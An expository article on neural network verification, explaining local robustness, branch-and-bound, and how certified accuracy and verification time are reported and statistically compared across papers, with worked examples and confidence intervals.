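# Certified accuracy and verification time as measures for comparing neural network verifiers

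## What a neural network verifier decides and the two numbers papers report

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a trained neural network. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the property is usually that no small change to a given image changes the class the network assigns to it. Ordinary classifiers often lack this property. Someone who knows the network can frequently find an adversarial example, an image altered too faintly for a person to notice that the network misclassifies even though it classified the original correctly. Researchers search for adversarial examples with programs called attacks, which typically follow the network's gradients towards a misclassification, but an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng,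 Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points to defences that looked successful when published but failed against later attacks. A verifier can prove that no change up to a given size causes a misclassification, though the proof takes computing time.

Papers that propose a new verifier, or a new component for an existing one, usually compare it with other verifiers by the share of test inputs it certifies and the average time it takes per input.

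### Local robustness

Suppose a network gives an input x one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let y be the correct class of x. The network is locally robust at x with perturbation radius ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every class j ≠ y.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so the condition lets all pixel values change at once, each by at most ε. The allowed inputs form a box around x. A radius of 2/255 means two brightness steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates. Even if only whole brightness steps count, each coordinate can take up to five values at this radius, so the box can contain about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, too many for any program to check one by one.

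*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states the task as minimising the margin f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all points x′ in the box, for each wrong class j. If the minimum is positive for every j, the network is robust at x. If it is negative for some j, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. The verifier needs only the sign of each minimum, so it often doesn't have to compute the exact value.

### Certified, falsified, undecided

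*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), defines an instance in the field's annual contest as a network, a property and a time limit. On each instance, the verifier either proves the property (certified), finds a counterexample (falsified), or does neither within the time limit (undecided).

Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network, but a certificate covers infinitely many inputs, so a reader has to trust the program that issued it. That program needs to be sound. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier as sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. Without soundness, the share of certified inputs is meaningless, since a program that certified everything would score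 highest. Soundness theorems tend to assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can become valid or invalid depending on the numerical details of how the network runs, and for the 2026 contest they fixed one software version for deciding whether counterexamples are valid.

The second guarantee is completeness, which means that the verifier settles every instance if given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier usually computes only a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound certifies the input, but Li and colleagues explain that a negative one could mean either that the network fails or that the bound is too loose. Incomplete methods exist because exact verification of ReLU networks, the most studied kind, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time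 polynomial in the network's size.

Complete and incomplete verifiers differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries, though users can resolve more by raising the limit.

The description above applies to deterministic verifiers. Probabilistic verifiers allow a small chance, such as 0.1%, of certifying an input that is not robust. Li and colleagues evaluate the two groups separately because their certificates provide different guarantees.

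### Branch-and-bound

The leading complete verifiers all use branch-and-bound, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The method suits networks of ReLU neurons. Each such neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). If z stays above zero throughout the box, the neuron is active and outputs z; if z stays below zero, it is inactive and outputs 0. Either way, the neuron is linear over the box, which makes it easy to reason about. Unstable neurons, whose z can take either sign within the box, cause the difficulty.

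The procedure keeps a list of regions still to prove, starting with the whole box, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a region and compute a lower bound on the margin there, with each unstable neuron replaced by a simple over-approximation.
2. If the bound is positive, the region is proved. Drop it.
3. Otherwise look for a counterexample in the region. If one turns up, stop: the instance is falsified.
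4. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and split the region into the part where z ≥ 0 and the part where z < 0. The neuron is linear in each part, so later bounds can be tighter. Put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier has certified the instance. The process must end, because a region with no unstable neurons left gives a linear problem that the verifier can solve exactly.

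Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give an example network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Its output is −a − b, and the task is to prove that the output always exceeds −5. A crude bound treats the neurons separately. Each can reach 4, so the output is at least −8, which is too low to prove the property. Splitting on a divides the inputs into two halves by the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so the output is at least −4. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other half, so one split is enough to certify the property.

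A tighter bound would have made even that split unnecessary. Between −4 and 4, a ReLU never rises above the line joining its end points, so a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 4, so the output is at least −4 without splitting. Verifier designers therefore choose between spending more time on each bound and exploring more regions.

The bounding method must also use the split. In the example, b drops to 0 only if the method knows that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 in that half. Fast bounding methods for graphics processors could not use such constraints until *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added them through extra parameters that the program tunes by gradient ascent. Any non-negative setting of those parameters gives a valid bound, so stopping the tuning early can only make the bound looser. The method is a core part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that many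 later researchers have used to test their branching rules.

### Why the choice of neuron matters

Step 4 doesn't specify which neuron to split, and a poor choice can make the proof longer. Suppose the small network has a third neuron, c = max(0, x₁ − x₂), which contributes 0.01c to the output. If a verifier with the crude bound splits on c first, the bound is still −8 in both halves. Each half then needs its own split on a, so the proof takes four regions instead of two. A useless split doubles the work that remains below it, and ten in a row multiply that work by 1,024. The rule for choosing which neuron to split is called the branching heuristic, and heuristics differ mainly in how much computation they use to predict which split will help.

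The choice of which neuron to split cannot make a sound verifier return a wrong answer. The two parts of a split together cover the whole region, so proofs for all the parts form a proof for the whole box, whatever the order of the splits. A counterexample is also valid however the search found it. Two heuristics in the same sound verifier therefore cannot contradict each other on an instance. They can differ only in how long they take and, under a time limit, in whether they finish.

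Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare their branching heuristic with the widely used BaBSR on a CIFAR-10 network called Deep. Neither ran out of time on any instance, so both reached the same verdicts, but BaBSR needed 1,699 branches per instance on average and their heuristic needed 8. The average times were much closer, at 9.8 and 7.1 seconds. The median branch counts were 1 and 0, because most instances were easy under either heuristic and a few hard ones produced nearly all of the difference in branches.

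### How a time limit turns slowness into lost certificates

Branch-and-bound may have to examine as many as 2^k regions when k neurons are unstable, and k depends heavily on training. Tjeng and colleagues compared two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLU neurons each. In one, about 121 neurons were unstable for a typical input, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. In the other, trained with a different procedure, about 546 were unstable and verification took 136 seconds on average. Their verifier passes the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, which also works by branching.

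Some instances will run past any practical time limit, and a slow search can then certify fewer properties. Wang and colleagues ran their verifier on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network called Base, with a limit of one hour per property. They kept the bounding method fixed and changed the branching heuristic. With BaBSR, 6% of the properties stayed undecided and the average time was 226 seconds. With FSB, which tests the most promising splits before choosing one, 3% stayed undecided and the average time was 118 seconds.

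FSB's lower average time largely reflects its fewer timeouts. If each timeout was counted as the full 3,600 seconds, BaBSR's six timeouts account for 216 seconds of its 226-second average, and FSB's three account for 108 of its 118. A handful of hard properties would then have decided both comparisons.

### Certified accuracy and average verification time

Certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for methods that train networks to be certifiable, reports it alongside natural accuracy, the fraction of inputs classified correctly. A misclassified input can never count as certified, because the box contains the unchanged image, which the network gets wrong. Average verification time is the total running time divided by the number of runs, though papers differ in which runs they include.

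A constructed example shows how the two numbers arise. A researcher tests ten inputs with a limit of 300 seconds each.

| Inputs | Outcome | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misclassified, verifier not run | – |
| 5 | Certified | 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 |
| 2 | Falsified | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | Undecided | 300, 300 |

Certified accuracy is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The average time could be about 2 seconds or more than a minute, depending on which of these runs the researcher includes.

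Users of a network care about its true robust accuracy, the share of inputs at which it is locally robust. Because the verifier is sound, the network is robust at the five certified inputs, so its true robust accuracy is at least 50%. It is at most 70%, because the network fails at three inputs, the misclassified one and the two with counterexamples. The network may or may not be robust at the two undecided inputs. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share of undecided inputs is the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

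In experiments, that width can be anything from zero to very large. With a limit of 1,200 seconds, Tjeng and colleagues decided every test input for several digit classifiers, which gave the exact robust accuracy of each. For another classifier, trained by a method poorly suited to their verifier, they could only bound robust accuracy between 69.2% and 85.6%. An older, incomplete verifier built for that training method certified 372 of the inputs on which theirs had timed out. At least those 372 inputs were therefore robust, and the certified accuracy was low partly because of the verifier.

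The time limit also determines whether a difference in speed affects certified accuracy or only verification time. Suppose a second verifier takes twice as long as the first on each of the ten inputs. With a limit of 300 seconds, both certify five inputs and differ only in their times. With a limit of 10 seconds, the first still certifies five, but the second certifies only four because it would need 16 seconds for the hardest of them. Changing only the limit lowers the second verifier's certified accuracy from 50% to 40%.

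## How published papers count certified inputs

Besides the time limit, a certified accuracy depends on which inputs researchers test, which of those they leave out, and what they count as a success. König and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed protocol for these decisions. They report that researchers typically test a new verifier on a few benchmarks, often built for that purpose, and don't explain how they chose the rival methods. Researchers have claimed the state of the art for several methods that no one has compared directly with each other.

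### Test sets in seven papers

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier on complete test sets of 10,000 images. Later papers mostly use samples. Li and colleagues tested every verifier on the same 100 randomly chosen test images. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) introduced MN-BaB, a verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly, and tested it on the first 1,000 test images for five established networks. For three new residual networks (ResNets, whose connections can skip layers), it used only the first 100 because the runs took so long.

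Two recent papers use test problems that are even further from a plain sample. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) tested Oliva, a verifier that changes the order in which branch-and-bound visits regions. They adjusted the perturbation radius for each image to avoid easy instances. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) added a new bounding step to an existing verifier, Marabou. They tested two networks on the first 100 images in a test set of handwritten digits, and four networks on only the first image.

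Some researchers still run verifiers on full test sets. Ladner and colleagues report that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 inputs for each of six networks while preparing a benchmark for the 2026 competition. Other benchmarks in the same competition contain 100 images per network, chosen at random after their proposers had filtered out easy cases.

| Source | Year | Networks | Inputs per network | Selection | Time limit per run | Range for true robust accuracy |
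|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | 2017 | 11 | 10,000 | Whole test set | 1,200 s | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 2020 | 14 | 100 | Random, same for all verifiers | 60 s | Yes |
| *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* | 2022 | 8 | 1,000 (five networks) or 100 (three) | First n | Not given with the results | Yes |
| König and colleagues | 2024 | 79 | 100 | Sampled | 3,600 s | No |
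| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 5 | 78 to 196 instances from 40 to 70 images | Radius adjusted to avoid easy cases | 1,000 s | No |
| Shmuel and Katz | 2026 | 6 | 100 images (two networks) or 1 image (four) | First n | 14,100 s | No |
| Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen's runs | 2026 | 6 | 10,000 | Whole test set | 1,000 s | Follows from the timeouts |
| Ladner and colleagues, vision transformers | 2026 | 2 | 100 | Random, after removing easy and attackable images | 100 s | No |
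| Ladner and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 2 | 100 | Random, after removing easy images | 100 s | No |

The main results tables in these papers give no confidence intervals to account for chance in the choice of inputs. The ranges in the last column instead reflect the inputs that stayed undecided, and they can be wide even when the sample is small. On the largest of the three ResNets, MN-BaB certified 23 of 100 images, and the upper bound on robust accuracy was 70%.

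The number of inputs also limits how finely a percentage can distinguish two verifiers. One image changes the result by 0.1 percentage points in a set of 1,000 and by a full point in a set of 100. The main MN-BaB results table prints every certified accuracy to one decimal place, so 51.5% for one network and 55.0% for another look equally precise, although the second figure could only have been a whole number.

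### Solved instances and certified inputs

König and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Shmuel and Katz all count solved instances, which include both certificates and counterexamples. The mix can be very uneven. König and colleagues ran three GPU verifiers on 2,500 instances from CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU neurons. At least one verifier solved 2,364 of them (95%), but 2,262 of those results were counterexamples and 102 were certificates, about 4% of all the instances. On the corresponding digit networks, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved instances were certificates.

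A program with a good attack but little ability to prove robustness could therefore have solved most of the CIFAR-10 instances. When comparing branching heuristics, it helps to count proofs of robustness and counterexamples separately, because an attack may find a counterexample before any branching starts, in which case the heuristic did not affect the result.

### Three denominators

Li and colleagues, Tjeng and colleagues and the MN-BaB paper all divide the number of certified inputs by the number tested. According to König and colleagues, the 2022 competition left misclassified images out of its image benchmarks. The third option is to remove easy cases as well and divide by the number of inputs that remain.

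Suppose a researcher tests 100 inputs, the network classifies 90 correctly, and a verifier certifies 45 of those. The verifier has then certified 45% of all inputs, or 50% of the correctly classified ones. If a quick attack finds counterexamples for 20 of the 90 and a quick bound certifies 30 of the 45, removing both groups leaves 40 inputs. The verifier certifies 15 of these, or 37.5%.

The denominator also changes how large a lead looks. Suppose a second verifier certifies the same inputs as the first and five more. It then certifies 50% of all inputs, 56% of the correctly classified ones, and 50% of the filtered ones. Those five inputs give it a lead of 5, 5.6 or 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

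The results of Li and colleagues include a real example of this. Their smallest network, trained on adversarial examples, classified 33 of the 100 test images correctly, and 22 of those withstood a standard attack. One complete verifier certified 19 images, while a fast bounding method called CROWN certified 15. These counts are 19% and 15% of all images, 58% and 45% of the correctly classified ones, and 86% and 68% of those that withstood the attack, so the same four-image lead can be reported as 4 percentage points or 18.

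Gains reported as percentages can also be ambiguous. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes an incomplete verifier that certifies up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks, which could mean 14 percentage points or 14% over the earlier count. For MN-BaB, the image counts show that the reported gains are relative. Its developers report a 20% gain on one ResNet from adding their joint constraints and a new branching heuristic, which raised the count from 46 to 55 images out of 100. On a second ResNet, the reported gain of 6% was an increase from 63 to 67 images.

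### What filtering changes

Filtering is useful because inputs that every verifier settles immediately don't help compare verifiers and take up places in a small sample. For the vision-transformer benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that a fast bound could already certify. After such filtering, the share of images certified no longer estimates the network's robustness. A verifier that certifies none of the remaining images might still certify most of the original test set. Readers could convert between the certified shares of the benchmark and the original test set if the proposers published how many images each filter removed.

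Removing every attackable image also removes a check on soundness, because certifying an instance that has a counterexample shows that a verifier is unsound. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes some attackable images for that reason, and they make up about 18% of its instances.

In the Oliva experiments, Zhang and colleagues filtered instances by adjusting the radius for each image. They started at 8/255 and ran a baseline branch-and-bound verifier. If the baseline needed at least one split, they kept the instance. If it found a counterexample without splitting, they tried a smaller radius, and if it proved the property without splitting, they tried a larger one. Because the radius can differ between images, the results don't measure robustness at any single radius.

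It is hard to say whether the filter favours Oliva. It could work against Oliva, which uses the same bounding method as the baseline, by removing instances that would have been easy for Oliva too, some of which might have been hard for α,β-CROWN. But the procedure also searches between radii that are clearly too small and radii that are clearly too large, where instances may contain counterexamples that take some searching to find. This could help Oliva, which is designed to reach counterexamples early and which its developers observe is particularly efficient on falsified instances. On the CIFAR-10 network called Base, Oliva's two variants solved 154 and 159 of 173 instances, against 58 for α,β-CROWN. The filter alone is unlikely to explain a lead that large, but the size of the lead could be quite different on an ordinary sample.

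### The first n images

When papers use the first 100 or 1,000 images of a test set, anyone can reconstruct the sample without a list of image numbers or a random seed, and researchers cannot pick the images that suit their method. Results from separate papers are also easier to compare. For example, the main MN-BaB comparison reuses the β-CROWN figures that Wang and colleagues published for four established networks.

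Copied percentages show only how many inputs each verifier certified, not which ones. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the table gives 46.3% for β-CROWN and 46.1% for one version of MN-BaB. The two verifiers may have certified nearly the same images, or their sets may differ on dozens of images, with the gains and losses almost cancelling out. Distinguishing these cases requires results for individual inputs.

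The first n images are also not a random sample, so they represent the rest of the test set only if the order of the file is unrelated to difficulty. Repeated use is probably the larger problem. When developers try several designs on the same 100 images and keep the one that certifies the most, part of its advantage may be specific to those images, and later papers that use the same images have the same problem. Shmuel and Katz took both of their 100-image benchmarks from an earlier paper.

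The queries on their other four networks are an extreme case of first-n selection. Each network contributes 36 queries, at four radii, all about the first digit in the test set, and together they make up 144 of the study's 344 queries. The new method solved 301 queries and the original Marabou solved 202. Of the 99 extra solved queries, 31 concern that one digit. These 31 show that the method helps on several kinds of network, but they are almost no evidence of how it would do on other digits.

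The Oliva benchmark has a milder version of the same problem. Its 173 instances for the Base network come from 53 images. Instances that share an image are likely to be similarly hard, so the 173 instances provide less information than instances from 173 different images would.

### What full test sets can settle

A full test set reveals small differences between verifiers that a sample can miss. For one digit classifier at a radius of 0.1, an earlier method had shown that at most 5.82% of the test digits were misclassified or open to attack. Tjeng and colleagues checked every digit conclusively and found that the exact figure was 4.38%. The earlier method had therefore failed to certify 144 robust digits out of 10,000. A random sample of 100 digits would contain one or two of these on average, and could easily contain none.

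If some runs time out, even testing the full test set gives only a range for robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet in the same study, Tjeng and colleagues certified 22.40% of the images, but the true robust accuracy could be as high as 22.71%.

Kaulen's runs left much larger gaps. The networks are a convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version of it, each trained for three combinations of dataset and radius. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues report.

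| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
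| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard CNN-7 leads by 5.76 points, or 576 images. But the wide network has 1,433 undecided images, compared with 658 for the standard one. If the same proportion of undecided images is robust in both networks, the wide network is more robust when that proportion exceeds about 74%. At 50%, the standard network stays ahead, 69.3% to 67.4%. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the 60,000 runs did not establish with certainty which network is more robust in any pair.

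This calculation assumes that the timeouts include only images that the network classifies correctly. Ladner and colleagues don't state this, but it is very likely, because a misclassified image is its own counterexample and a verifier can falsify the property at once. The totals are also consistent with this assumption, since certified images and timeouts for the wide network add up to 74.61%, below its standard accuracy of 85.37%. The overlap at 2/255 would disappear only if more than 850 of the 1,433 timeouts were misclassified images.

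These figures also limit how much a better branching heuristic could improve certified accuracy. On the standard CNN-7 at 8/255, it could add at most the 134 undecided images, or 1.34 points, to what α,β-CROWN certified in 1,000 seconds. A random sample of 100 images would include one or two of these on average. At 2/255, the sample would include about seven undecided images for the standard network and 14 for the wide one. When few images are undecided, two good heuristics will have almost the same certified accuracy, even if their speeds differ greatly.

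### The cost of a full run

The main argument for small samples is that they take less computing time. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight CPUs for each of two digit classifiers that averaged under four seconds per image. Another of their digit classifiers averaged 312 seconds per image, so 10,000 images would take about 36 days on the same machine. They reported averages over 100 images when they compared the smallest adversarial changes, which is a harder task than checking one fixed radius.

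Timeouts account for much of the computing time. In Kaulen's experiments, 2,994 runs timed out at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing, not counting the 57,006 runs that finished. Running the inputs in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computing.

Verification time multiplies when researchers compare several methods. Li and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for each of 100 images on 14 networks, or at most 23 hours per verifier. Running around 20 verifiers with all their settings still took about two and a half months. With the same time limit, running a single verifier on the full test sets could have taken 97 days.

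Tests of branching heuristics have the same problem, because researchers need to change one component at a time. The MN-BaB paper compares nine configurations on two ResNets. If its average times cover all 100 images, the comparison took about 2.2 days of computing on one GPU. With 10,000 images, it would have taken about 221 days.

Researchers also have to divide limited compute among several networks. Testing one network on a full test set takes 10,000 runs per verifier. With 7,900 runs, König and colleagues could test 100 images on each of 79 networks. Their study, which covered several radii, used about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. Full test sets would have required 100 times as much compute.

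## Sampling error in certified accuracy

Testing 100 images instead of 10,000 saves most of the computing time, but the certified accuracy then depends partly on which 100 images are used. Standard statistical formulas show how large this effect is. Researchers who test language models have recently begun to discuss the same formulas, because they also report success rates on a limited number of questions.

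### The standard error

Suppose a researcher draws n inputs at random from a very large population on which the certified accuracy would be p. Score each certified input 1 and every other input 0. The average score is p. A score of 1 lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p, while a score of 0 lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error,

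√(p(1 − p)/n),

which measures how far a sample's certified accuracy typically falls from p.

In large samples, the certified accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Researchers don't know p, so they put the certified accuracy into the standard error formula in its place and report the certified accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This range is a 95% confidence interval, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

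| Inputs tested | 95% margin at p = 0.5 | 95% margin at p = 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.6 points |

The margin is widest at p = 0.5. Halving it takes four times as many inputs.

### Percentages near 0% and 100%

The simple formula fails when certified accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a verifier certifies none of 100 inputs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the verifier might certify other inputs. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the fast bounding method CROWN certified two of 200 images of handwritten digits, or 1.0%. The simple interval for this result runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, but certified accuracy cannot be negative.

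The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For each candidate value of p, it uses the standard error that this value would imply, and it keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed share. If p̂ is the observed share and z = 1.96, the interval contains every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

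[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For zero successes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. For the two digits out of 200, it runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The Wilson and simple intervals are nearly the same when the success rate is close to 50%. With 50 successes in 100, the Wilson interval is 40.4% to 59.6% and the simple interval is 40.2% to 59.8%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests, with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close to 95%. Bowyer et al. accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions, where Miller's advice works best. For a verifier tested on 100 images, the Wilson interval is safer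 and takes no extra work.

Undecided inputs add uncertainty beyond sampling error. On the MN-BaB ResNet, 23 of 100 images were certified and the upper bound was 70, leaving 47 undecided. The Wilson interval for 23 out of 100 starts at 15.8%, and the one for 70 out of 100 ends at 78.1%. If the 100 images were a random sample, the network's robust accuracy on new images could plausibly lie anywhere between these figures. Testing more images would reduce the sampling error, but the gap due to undecided inputs would remain until a verifier decided more of them.

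### Tested inputs and new inputs

Sampling error matters only for claims about untested inputs. When a researcher runs a deterministic verifier on 100 images, the number it certifies is a fact about those images and needs no confidence interval. But most readers want to know how the verifier would perform on other images of the same kind. Miller makes this explicit by treating test questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of possible questions.

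A third possibility lies between these two. Researchers may test a random sample of n images and want the certified accuracy on the complete test set of N. Each tested image then leaves one fewer unknown, and the standard error shrinks by the finite-population correction,

√((N − n)/(N − 1)).

With 1,000 images from a test set of 10,000, the finite population correction is 0.949, which reduces the margin of error at p = 0.5 from 3.1 to 2.9 percentage points. With 100 images, the margin falls only from 9.80 to 9.75 points. With all 10,000, the correction is zero because the sample is the whole test set.

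The correction does not apply to claims about new images. The 66.04% from Kaulen's full run on the standard CNN-7 has no sampling error for the CIFAR-10 test set, but it has a margin of error of about 0.9 points as an estimate for new images from the same source.

Such new images exist for handwritten digits. The usual test set, from the MNIST collection, contains 10,000 digits, but its creators assembled 60,000 and never distributed the other 50,000. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructs all 60,000, so researchers could compare certified accuracy on the usual 10,000 with certified accuracy on digits that no one used to develop a verifier.

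### First-n samples and repeated images

All these formulas assume random sampling, but many papers use the first n images instead. In MNIST, image order is related to difficulty. LeCun, Cortes and Burges state in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that the first 5,000 test digits are "cleaner and easier than the last 5000". Census Bureau employees wrote the first half, and high-school students wrote the second.

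Suppose a verifier can certify 80% of the first half of the MNIST test set and 70% of the second half, so 75% of the whole set. The first 1,000 digits would give a result near 80%, with a margin of about 2.5 points, and the interval would usually miss the true 75%. Extending the sample to the first 5,000 digits would narrow the interval but not move it towards 75%. Shmuel and Katz used the first 100 MNIST digits and Müller and colleagues used the first 1,000, both entirely from the easier half. A random sample of the same size would have taken about as long to run.

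The formulas also assume independent results, but the 173 Oliva instances for the Base network come from only 53 images. If results for the same image were unrelated, the margin at p = 0.5 would be ±7.5 points. If all instances from an image had the same result, the benchmark would contain about 53 independent observations, and the margin would be at least ±13.5 points. The true margin lies between these two cases.

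Miller gives a formula for such clusters, which adds the products of the deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance. The corrected standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected intervals are too narrow when the sample is small, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

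### Two verifiers on the same inputs

Wang and colleagues report that their verifier, β-CROWN, certified 46.3% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a network called ConvSmall, while PRIMA, the incomplete verifier by Müller and colleagues, certified 44.6%. The separate 95% confidence intervals are 43.2% to 49.4% for β-CROWN and 41.5% to 47.7% for PRIMA. They overlap widely, which might suggest that the difference is noise.

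Checking whether the intervals overlap is the wrong test for two reasons. The first is that, even for independent samples, the standard error of a difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than SE_A + SE_B, so two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is statistically significant. Correcting for this alone would not change the conclusion here, because the difference of 1.7 points would still be smaller than its margin of error of 4.4 points.

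The second reason is that both verifiers ran on the same images. Much of the variation in each percentage comes from how hard the sampled images are, so a sample with many easy images raises both. This shared variation cancels when a researcher compares the verifiers image by image. Miller shows that this pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores, without requiring extra data, and recommends it whenever two systems answer the same questions.

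For certified-or-not results, a paired comparison depends on the discordant instances. Let b be the number of inputs that only the first verifier certifies, and c the number that only the second certifies. The difference in certified accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The 1.7-point difference means that β-CROWN certified 17 more images than PRIMA (b − c = 17). If β-CROWN certified every image that PRIMA did and 17 others, the margin of error is 0.8 points instead of 4.4. If it certified 60 images that PRIMA did not and failed to certify 43 that PRIMA did, the margin is 2.0 points and the confidence interval includes zero.

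### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's exact test gives the probability that a split at least as uneven as the observed one would arise by chance. The test ignores inputs on which the verifiers agree, since these provide no evidence about which verifier certifies more. If the verifiers were equally good on the population, each discordant input would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. With d = b + c discordant inputs, and b the larger count, the two-sided p-value is

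p = 2 × [C(d, b) + C(d, b + 1) + … + C(d, d)] / 2^d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d inputs, and results above 1 count as 1. The same calculation, applied to any set of wins and losses, is called the sign test.

If one verifier certifies five inputs that the other misses, and the other certifies none that the first misses, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With a sixth such input, the p-value falls to 0.031, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

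| Split of discordant inputs | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6–0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 7–1 | 6 | 0.070 |
| 8–1 | 7 | 0.039 |
| 17–0 | 17 | 0.00002 |
| 60–43 | 17 | 0.11 |

With five or fewer discordant inputs, no split can give a p-value below 0.05, whatever the size of the test set. A 5–0 split has the same p-value on 100 images as on 10,000, although the gain is 5 percentage points on 100 images and 0.05 on 10,000. The p-value measures the evidence for a difference in either direction, so readers also need the net gain to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

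The exact test is also safer than the approximate margin when discordant inputs are few. For a 5–0 split on 100 images, the paired formula above gives a gain of 5 points with a margin of 4.3. This interval excludes zero, so the gain appears significant, but the exact p-value is 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that paired intervals based on the normal approximation are too narrow in small samples.

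### β-CROWN against PRIMA

On ConvSmall, β-CROWN certified 17 more images than PRIMA, and this difference is significant at the 0.05 level under every possible split of the images that only one of them certified. The two certified accuracies alone don't establish this, because they are compatible with both a 17–0 split, which would be decisive, and a 60–43 split, which would be weak evidence. Wang and colleagues don't list results for individual images, but another column in their table limits the possible splits. An attack failed to find counterexamples for 48.1% of the images, or 481. A sound verifier can certify only images from this group, because the others are misclassified or have counterexamples. β-CROWN certified 463 of the 481, so PRIMA alone can have certified at most the remaining 18. The most even split possible is therefore 35–18, which has a p-value of about 0.03.

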